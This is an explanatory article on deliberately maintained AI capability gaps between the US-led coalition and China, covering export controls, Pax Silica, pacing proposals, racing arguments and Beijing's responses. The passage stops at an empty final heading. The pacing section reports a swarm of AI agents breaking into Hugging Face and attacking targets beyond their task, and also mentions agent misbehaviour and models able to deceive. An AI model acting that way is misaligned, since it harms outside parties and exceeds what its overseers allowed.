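# Deliberately maintained capability gaps between blocs and the safety incentives of excluded states

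## What a maintained capability gap is

A capability gap in artificial intelligence (AI) is the difference between what a leading bloc of states can build or deploy and what another state can. Such gaps open and close through ordinary competition, but a maintained gap is one that governments try to preserve by withholding the chips, models, machinery or knowledge that the trailing state needs to catch up. The states that share the lead and agree to withhold these things form a coalition. A state they shut out is an excluded state, whether or not anyone regards it as an enemy. In the current debate, the coalition is the United States and its allies, and the most important excluded state is China.

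Supporters of a maintained gap, including American officials and some AI companies, argue that a secure lead would ease the race to build powerful AI and leave time to make it safe. Critics reply that exclusion pushes a state to hurry, hide its work and take risks, or even to attack the leading bloc. Both sides are predicting how a government behaves when others hold it back, and the evidence comes from formal models, experiments, earlier attempts to deny technology to rivals, and the controls on chip exports to China that the United States began in October 2022.

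The size of a gap depends on the unit used to measure it. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, cites an analysis of computing power, or compute. The analysis projects that Huawei, a leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce 4% as much compute as its American rival Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance between the two countries' top models at about 3%. Both figures can be right, because Huawei's output leaves out the chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent abroad, and a few points on a test can stand for many months of work. Months are the most common unit because they convert most directly into time for safety. The leader's safety margin is the part of its lead that it could spend on testing, security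 and alignment (making a system pursue the goals its makers intend) before a rival overtakes it.

### Ordinary leads, head starts and fixed ratios

Part of the American lead in AI would remain even if governments lifted every control. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) attributed Chinese developers' compute shortage to export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The part of the lead that comes from this difference in spending is an ordinary lead. The maintained gap is only the part that would shrink if governments lifted their restrictions, and nobody can observe that part directly.

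In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that derives from the United States. The American-derived part includes smuggled chips, espionage, staff who return home, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They are interested in pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI below maximum speed so that safety work can keep up. For that purpose, they argue, the useful number is the gap that would remain if American companies slowed down. A lagging country that relies mostly on the leader's outputs would slow down too, whereas one that can advance on its own would narrow the gap.

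A temporary head start differs from a maintained gap because nobody acts to prolong it. For example, the first company to sell a new kind of phone has a head start until competitors take the phone apart and learn how to copy it.

A treaty can also set a gap. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to hold their battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted the smaller number in return for a ceiling on the other two navies. It could also leave the treaty, and in 1934 it announced that it would. In a maintained AI gap, the leader accepts no ceiling, and the excluded state has not consented to the gap and has no agreement it could leave.

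### The tools of denial

Export controls are the main way to maintain the gap. A company needs a licence to ship listed goods to listed destinations, and the licensing agency can refuse. The American controls cover advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Without the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, Chinese factories have to make advanced chips with older equipment, with more waste and at a higher cost per chip, as Chan explained. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. These goods are much easier to control than ideas because few companies make them and inspectors can count them.

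A Chinese developer can, however, use American chips without importing them, by renting them in a data centre in Southeast Asia. Anthropic cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a rule addressing this practice, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or in another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard in 2023, and far fewer than frontier developers use.

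Limits on model access are a newer tool, and companies have imposed many of them without any government order. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by people or firms from China and other restricted regions, wherever those companies are located. *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (Seth, 2026) reported that the US government also restricted access in early June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The order made no exception for allies, so it excluded everyone but Americans until access returned three weeks later. Measures against distillation also count as access limits, since a rival that can query a model at scale can copy much of what it does.

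Secrecy is harder to classify because developers also have commercial reasons for it. Most leading American developers keep their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and publish less of their research than they once did, and they would probably do this even if China had no AI industry. Secrecy becomes a means of maintaining a gap when a government asks for it, or when a company strengthens its security specifically against foreign intelligence services.

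Other US rules limit the flow of money and expertise to China. A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 restricts American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. The controls of October 2022 also barred Americans without a licence from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and several American engineers left their jobs in China as a result.

### Pax Silica

None of these tools works for long if an ally sells what the United States withholds. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, remarked in an interview that a chip's design, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may be in three different countries. Open Magazine relayed the interview in *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. Helberg launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate the supply chains behind AI, from minerals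 to data centres, and it had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. The European Union signed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Netherlands, home of ASML, joined in its own right.

The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, names no country and bans no exports. Its signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners, and they recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Ten governments went a little further on 15 November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), they proposed five working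 groups, including one on technology security, and again did not name China. The State Department had earlier announced $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but the outlet could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or how much had been spent.

Pax Silica is therefore a weak instrument of denial, and the actual refusals still come from national licensing law. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists the complaints against it: its commitments are not binding, its aims are diffuse, and Canada and Mexico are missing. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* presents it as more transactional than the Biden administration's policies and less committed to restricting access to frontier AI. Helberg has defended selling some chips to China. The Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*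 reports him saying that winning takes "the best innovation and the most diffusion", and that officials review each licence for advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. Members are not fully trusted either. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the November chip rule added a licence requirement for shipments to Singapore, on the ground that chips might be diverted from there.

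### Racing, cutting corners and the security dilemma

Suppose two couriers are driving to the same customer, who will pay only the first to arrive. They are racing if each speeds up because the other might get there sooner. A courier cuts corners if she accepts more risk of an accident to gain speed, for example by skipping the brake check and taking a wet bend at 60 kilometres an hour when 40 would be safe. At every bend, the couriers face a trade-off between safety and performance. A courier who knows she is twenty minutes ahead can use ten of those minutes to take the bends more slowly and still win, but she doesn't have to.

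AI developers face the same choice when they decide how long to test a model before releasing it, or whether to train a stronger model before they understand the last one. Anthropic argues that a close race between American and Chinese companies would push both to release models sooner and with fewer checks, and would make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. On this view, a large lead lets the leader slow down.

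But the courier behind also reacts, and states react with more at stake. The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind, so that both may end up worse off although neither wanted a conflict. The dilemma is most severe when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI chips are a clear example, since the same cluster can train a model to find tumours or to find security holes in a power company's software. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers American export controls, described the November rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Helberg described the San Francisco Declaration as shared responsibility for critical technology. *San Francisco Declaration Can't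 Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration an "exclusive small circle" and a blockade of the supply chain.

The dilemma applies, though, only if both states mainly want to be safe. If the excluded state wants dominance, reassurance will not slow it, and denial does less harm than the theory suggests. Much of the disagreement over maintained gaps is about whether Beijing mainly wants safety or dominance.

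### Less racing and safer work are different things

Whether a gap reduces racing is a separate question from whether it makes what the excluded state builds more or less safe, but writers on both sides often answer one and treat the other as settled. Suppose the courier who is behind can rent only an old van. He covers less ground in an hour, and he may even give up the race. But if he keeps racing, he has more reason to skip the brake check, and the van's brakes were worse to begin with.

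A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a state with free access to chips trains ten successively stronger models in a decade, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If denial limits the state to six models and it remains as careful as before, the risk falls to 5.9%. But if scarce compute and the pressure to catch up lead it to cut its testing, and the chance per model rises to 3%, the risk over the decade is 16.7%, even though the programme is slower. The break-even point is about 1.7% per model, so a modest loss of care is enough to cancel the benefit of training 40% fewer models.

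Conversely, an excluded state might hurry more than before but, because it lacks compute, build weaker systems whose failures do less damage.

### A lead of two years and a lead without end

Most current proposals ask for a lead of one to two years while very powerful AI arrives, not permanent superiority. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Whether that would be long enough is disputed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Lifland (2026) argues that very low risk requires many years of slowdown. The American lead is "nowhere near that long", Lifland writes, so reducing risk that far probably requires an agreement with China.

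Duration also matters to the excluded state because it affects whether waiting is worthwhile. A company whose competitor holds a patent can wait because it knows when the patent expires. If reaching the frontier is worth 100 and the excluded state discounts the future by 10% a year, access in two years is worth 81 to it today, and access in twenty years about 12. A crash programme with little testing might be worth 30 after allowing for the chance of disaster. That is worse than waiting two years, but better than waiting more than about eleven. A state that expects never to catch up gains nothing from waiting. This calculation omits the possibility that the state gives up.

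This calculation depends on when the excluded state believes the gap will end, and the proposals send mixed signals about that. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the lead is 12 to 24 months "and the lead is growing", because more compute yields better algorithms and AI systems help to build their successors. A reader in Beijing could reasonably take that for a permanent gap that starts at 12 to 24 months. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" lasting preponderance at all. If Rhodium is right, the coalition could suffer the consequences of seeming to want a permanent lead without ever getting one.

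### Where things stood in December 2026

American AI companies lead their Chinese competitors. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three American frontier companies with dozens of capable Chinese developers. Chan put the Chinese lag at "several months or more" in April 2026, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that it might reach nine months. The United States requires licences for advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and, above the November threshold, chips that serve Chinese customers from data centres abroad. Data centres already above that threshold had 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The same rule extended licensing to chip shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers.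 Morrison Foerster notes that it also removed the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025. This leaves the companies that own the models largely responsible for protecting them.

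## The case that a lead buys time for safety

Supporters of a maintained gap want the leader to get well ahead first, partly by slowing its rival, and then give up some of that lead to work more carefully.

### From *Situational Awareness* to pacing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress many years of progress into perhaps one. He argued that a country only a month or two ahead of its rival would have to rush through that year, while a country with a lead of a year or two could use part of it for extra alignment work.

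Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies hold the lead in AI. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build quickly, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that support it. Amodei mainly wanted the lead to let democracies set the terms politically, and he said little about using it to improve safety.

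Amodei joined the two ideas in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly strong model. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* reported his view that the model proved the need for chip controls. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he agreed with opponents of AI legislation that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed down. He proposed using export controls to create a lead. If the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own systems safe. He called this his best guess and admitted that it "may be futile".

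In May 2026, Anthropic based a policy programme on the guess. It asked governments to stop chip smuggling and offshore access, deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI, to reach the lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked the leading companies to start slowing down. Amodei had changed his mind because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and attacked other targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

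His plan has three steps: companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November he followed it with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for American legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he still wants the export controls.

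### The steps and their premises

The argument starts from the claim that close rivals release models too early and that their governments are afraid to regulate them. This can justify a lead over China only if competition with China causes these problems. That is plausible for governments, since opponents of AI laws regularly cite China. It is less clear for companies, because American companies also race each other. Amodei himself blames commercial incentives for the "race to the bottom", and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash. If OpenAI would rush a model out to beat Anthropic, a two-year lead over Alibaba will not stop it. Amodei therefore calls for coordination among companies in democracies, which he concedes is legally difficult and needs government support.

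A lead of 12 to 24 months is supposed to remove the competitive pressure. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American companies release models in 2028 that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030. This assumes that governments can produce and keep a lead of that size. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put the actual lead at six to nine months, so the coalition would have to add at least three months and perhaps eighteen. Developing models faster would defeat the purpose, so the argument depends heavily on export controls, which lengthen the lead by slowing the rival.

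The leader then has to use its extra time for alignment and evaluation. A later section examines whether leaders do so, in theory and in practice. Even if they do, the extra time has to be useful. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Today's models can, which gives researchers something to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce" the risk.

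Lifland wants many years of slowdown. He doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up safety research. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try for an international deal. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

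The lead is also meant to give the coalition leverage over Beijing. Anthropic holds that safety talks go best when the American lead is large. That is true only if a rival becomes more willing to bargain as it falls behind. Salib (2026) warns in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second.

These arguments would equally support a Chinese lead, unless it matters who is ahead. Anthropic thinks it does, because authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to watch and punish other people, and powerful AI could remove that dependence. It adds that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies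 must be able to defend themselves, but calls the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count, and how China would react to an overwhelming American lead.

### The arithmetic of spending a lead

Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead, meaning its rival needs 12 months at its current speed to reach where the leader is now. If the leader slows to half the rival's speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after 24 months. In general, a leader that starts G months ahead and moves at a fraction s of its rival's speed keeps its lead for G ÷ (1 − s) months.

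In those 24 months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 12 months at the rival's speed, so it gains 12 months for safety work. It would gain the same 12 months by stopping for a year, or by slowing to three-quarters of the rival's speed, in which case the lead would last 48 months. If the two sides are equally fast at full effort, a 12-month lead allows 12 months of delay, however the leader spreads it out.

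A leader that uses its entire lead for safety work ends up level with its rival, and with more powerful systems than before. The strategy was supposed to prevent this, so only part of the lead is available as a safety margin. In Amodei's example, the leader uses six months of a twenty-four-month lead and keeps eighteen. Using six months of the present lead of six to nine months would leave three at most.

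### What a compute advantage adds

The time a lead buys also depends on whether the leader is faster. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's multiyear lead in compute matters more than its few months' lead in research. By Parrack's estimate, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, though a leading American company's advantage over a Chinese counterpart is smaller, about 3.5 to 1.

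More compute lets a company run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers, but research is hard to divide up because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack therefore estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides' models are equally capable.

At full effort, the American company makes as much progress in one month as the Chinese company makes in 1.9 months. A 12-month lead therefore grows to almost 23 months in a year. To hold the gap constant, the leader has to match its rival's speed, which is only 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 53%, of its own full speed. The table shows how far ahead a leader is after one year if it starts 12 months ahead.

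| Leader's speed, as a share of its own full speed | Lead after a year if both sides are equally fast at full effort | Lead after a year if the leader is 1.9 times as fast at full effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.0 months | 22.8 months |
| 75% | 9.0 months | 17.1 months |
| 52.6% | 6.3 months | 12.0 months |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 11.4 months |
| 25% | 3.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 0% | none | none |

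A leader with the speed advantage loses only 0.6 months of lead a year when it runs at half its full speed. At that rate, a 12-month lead would last 20 years, compared with two years without the advantage.

The saving in compute is larger than the loss of speed. A company that matches its rival's research compute uses 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 29%, of its own, and can put the rest into safety, security or serving customers. Parrack also suggests that the United States could use twice as much compute for research as China does, which would still let it pull ahead, but more slowly.

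Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show what this could look like inside a company. Each company would disclose how it divides its compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, research on new capabilities falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough and would use it to set up something more durable.

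### The assumptions behind the 53%

The conversion from compute to speed is the least certain part. Parrack's speed advantage of 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, which would mean a company needs four times the compute to double its speed. If research is harder to do in parallel and speed grows only with the cube root of compute, the advantage falls to about 1.5 and the leader has to run at 66% of full speed to hold its lead.

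Estimates of compute also vary. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. Wang's figure is about 7 to 1, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at 10 to 1 and growing. If the ratio between leading companies changes in proportion, the break-even speed falls between roughly 50% and 63%, so the conclusion holds for all of these figures.

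It is much more sensitive to how China distributes its compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one company to match the leaders. It judged that China had enough for a training run on about 100,000 chips, the scale of the largest American ones it considered, though a single model might need millions by 2030. If Beijing merged programmes and doubled its best developer's compute, the 3.5-fold American advantage would fall to 1.75-fold, and the break-even speed would rise to about 76%. If it gathered 3.5 times as much compute in one place as its best developer has now, the American company would have no room to slow down, unless the American companies pooled their compute as well.

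The calculation also holds only while the chip controls remain effective. If China could buy all the chips it wanted, the ratio would depend on money and electricity, and a slower American programme would be much riskier. In that sense, Parrack's case for pacing also supports maintaining the gap.

Copying could shorten the lead or make it last longer. A rival that steals a finished model gets the whole lead at once, whatever its research speed. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recalls that the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employee accounts, and argues that theft of an automated researcher would leave the American companies "no lead to burn" on safety. But a rival that relies on copying the leader's work slows down when the leader does, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,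 2026) counts among the benefits of a US slowdown. Suppose that 40% of the rival's progress comes from such copying and rises and falls with the leader's speed. If two equally fast sides start 12 months apart and the leader halves its speed, the rival drops to 80% of its own. The lead then lasts 40 months, instead of the 24 it would last if the rival kept its full speed.

### The objection that the lead is too thin

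Many people who support chip controls reject the slowdown. Leavy (2026) objects to it in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Thiessen (2026) does so in a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, based on an interview with Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. If the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, the United States could build more and catch up. But better AI helps build better AI, so a country that falls behind might never recover. On this view, a lead of a few months is too small for the United States to risk giving up any of it.

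Parrack replies that these critics are protecting the wrong lead. A research lead of a few months can disappear overnight if China steals the model weights, and the companies are not on course to keep out a state's hackers without help. A slower pace would give them time to improve their security. The lead in compute is harder to steal. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China put half its compute into research and the United States used the same amount for research, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else.

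Parrack also questions whether hurrying saves time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these problems. This evidence comes from one company, though, and nobody knows how many of the setbacks more testing would have prevented.

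Brose's fear of a permanent loss can be restated in Parrack's terms. If China drew level, American companies would still do research 1.9 times as fast and could pull ahead again. If China got ahead, its better models would speed up its own research, and if they did so by a factor of more than 1.9, the United States could not catch up. A small Chinese lead would probably not have that effect, but a large one might. The reply therefore answers the worry about losing a few months well, but it is weaker if a slowdown continued long after China had overtaken the United States.

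Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, credits the compute argument to earlier work, notably by Lennart Heim for RAND. Heim's version shows why an advantage in deployment is easier to defend than one at the frontier. Even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so China could keep up in training while lacking the capacity to spread AI through its economy. The implications for safety are mixed, because the United States could slow down without becoming the weaker power but might still face a Chinese model as capable as its own, and with it the close race that Anthropic wants to avoid.

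### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. Karpf points out that the company is winning the AI race while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that it advertises a potential market of $30 trillion. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, Chinese companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. Measures against distillation would protect its models from cheaper imitations, and limiting the whole industry's pace could help whichever company is ahead when the limit starts. Amodei says one merit of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage".

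Anthropic gives up revenue by turning away customers under Chinese ownership, and Amodei maintains that it has repeatedly sacrificed revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. A company can also be right about a policy that benefits it. But Anthropic has both inside knowledge and a reason to persuade when it estimates the size of the American lead and the harm distillation does, so those estimates deserve more outside checking than the arithmetic does. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all.

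## The case that exclusion makes everyone less safe

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, answered *Machines of Loving Grace* in the month it appeared with *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if a coalition scales up quickly and blocks its rivals, this "virtually guarantees" that China will race too, and that both sides will then cut corners. Legal scholars and philosophers have since reached similar conclusions through other arguments. These depend on different facts, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

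### A threatened state races harder

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from assumptions that advocates of a race already hold. These are that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that a Chinese government fitting this description could no more tolerate an American monopoly than Washington could tolerate a Chinese one. It would speed up its own development, steal American results or, in the worst case, attack. They add that Amodei gave Beijing good reason to worry when he wrote of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

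They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9.

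That threshold is low because Katzke and Futerman think a lone winner gains so little. The winner might end up at war, lose control of its own system, or give whoever commands the system enough power to overthrow the government at home. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A coalition that announces its intention to stay ahead probably makes Beijing less confident that its rival will hold back, so exclusion could start a race that neither side wanted.

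Katzke and Futerman also concede that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. So the United States could in principle keep its chip controls and renounce superintelligence, if it could convince Beijing that the renunciation was sincere.

Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can create one, because each government treats the other's latest investment as proof of hostile intent (*The AI Race Isn't Real*, on the legal site Lawfare, 2026). Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, found that the Chinese Communist Party seemed mostly interested in particular applications of AI, and warned that an American crash programme could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but fear that Washington could goad it into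 trying (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

This argument assumes that China is not already racing as hard as it can. Those who favour a lead reply that China sought self-reliance before the chip controls. The industrial plan Made in China 2025, published in 2015, aimed for 70% domestic content in core components and materials within ten years, and a 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In a July 2026 statement, China's Ministry of Commerce also said that Chinese AI companies had long given equal weight to self-reliance and open cooperation. The plans show that China wanted its own chips and models before 2022, but not how fast it would have moved without the controls.

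Another difficulty is that the critics' own evidence so far counts against Tegmark's "virtually guarantees". If Rendall and his co-authors were right in October 2026 that China was still not racing to superintelligence, then four years of chip controls had not provoked the reaction they fear. That reaction may still come, especially if Beijing starts to take superintelligence as seriously as some Americans do.

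### Close rivals and the case for a truce

When DeepSeek released its r1 model in January 2025, Amodei concluded that the United States needed tighter chip controls. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, concluded that the United States and China should call off their AI race. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, may as well run, but two runners who start side by side should agree to cancel.

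Suppose winning a race is worth 50 to each side, losing is worth −100 and cancelling the race is worth 0. An even race is then worth −25 to each side, so both want to cancel. A side prefers to race only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds. Now suppose chip controls raise the American chance of winning from 55% to 75%. The United States would now prefer to race, while China would want to cancel even more than before. On these numbers, the large lead that Anthropic wants before safety talks would make China more willing to bargain but give the United States less reason to.

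Goldstein and Salib accept that racing can be rational for a side that is far ahead, or when each advance is worth more than the last, as it would be if better AI sped up the economy and the proceeds funded still better AI. But when the two sides are nearly tied, they think extra effort gains little because the rival can match it. They propose a joint American-Chinese laboratory at the frontier, with shared control and profits, so that both countries get powerful systems at the same time.

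The reply is that parity also creates pressure to race. Goldstein and Salib concede that if winning and losing are the only options, the runners at the starting line should "run like mad". Katzke and Futerman think China might refrain from attacking an American project if it believed it could win, but they concede that this would take a race so close that neither side had any safety margin. They argue for an agreement, and without one, two equal rivals could be in more danger than two unequal ones.

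### Beijing's objections to the pacing plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Two days later, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it, and spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo said all parties should work together. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

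The more specific objections came from Chinese commentators. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology analyst Xiang Ligang called the plan contradictory because Amodei admits that global pacing needs China's cooperation but also wants to restrict China's access to chips and models. The article quoted Amodei's hope that the restrictions would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period he considers most important geopolitically. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Anthropic wants protection from cheaper Chinese open models.

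Some press reports confused these answers with an earlier dispute. On 9 September, three days before the essay, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry was responding to American accusations of distillation.

China has interests in this argument too, since it wants the chips and its companies compete with Anthropic by giving models away. It is also promoting its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China Daily (2026) presents as a way to build consensus and a fair environment for AI. Guo's published answer contains no offer to slow down. It does confirm that Beijing publicly treats the plan as hostile, which the first argument requires, but a press conference is weak evidence of what the government will do. Xiang's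 complaint about a contradiction is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on trusting Beijing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, raised the same problem in an Associated Press article carried by ABC News. If the United States wants China's help on safety while it restricts China's compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

### Losing access to safety knowledge

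No state wants its rival to lose control of a powerful AI system, so even enemies have a reason to share what they know about preventing it. Rendall and his co-authors worry that racing makes joint safety research much harder, and they would start by bringing Chinese experts into the existing international forums. Tegmark applies the same reasoning to companies, arguing that a developer with a working plan for controlling its AI should want competitors to have it too, in case one of them builds a powerful system first.

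Exclusion can damage these channels even when nobody intends it to. The leading American companies set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices. According to a May 2026 commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now also use it to coordinate against unauthorised distillation, as part of a new round of technology controls. A Chinese developer has little reason to share its safety problems with a body that is also working to keep it out.

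Much safety knowledge is public, which weakens the argument's assumption that denying a state chips also denies it this knowledge. Export controls don't stop a researcher in Beijing from reading a paper on alignment. But the researcher may lack the compute to repeat an experiment on a large model, or informal knowledge such as what went wrong in a training run that nobody wrote up.

Rendall's group cites a Cold War precedent that supports both sides of the argument. While the United States and its allies were withholding advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A coalition can therefore withhold technology from a rival and still share safety methods with it, provided somebody makes the effort. The comparison is limited because some alignment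 methods make AI more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Training on human feedback, for example, began as safety research and became a standard way to turn a raw model into a product.

### Theft and improvisation

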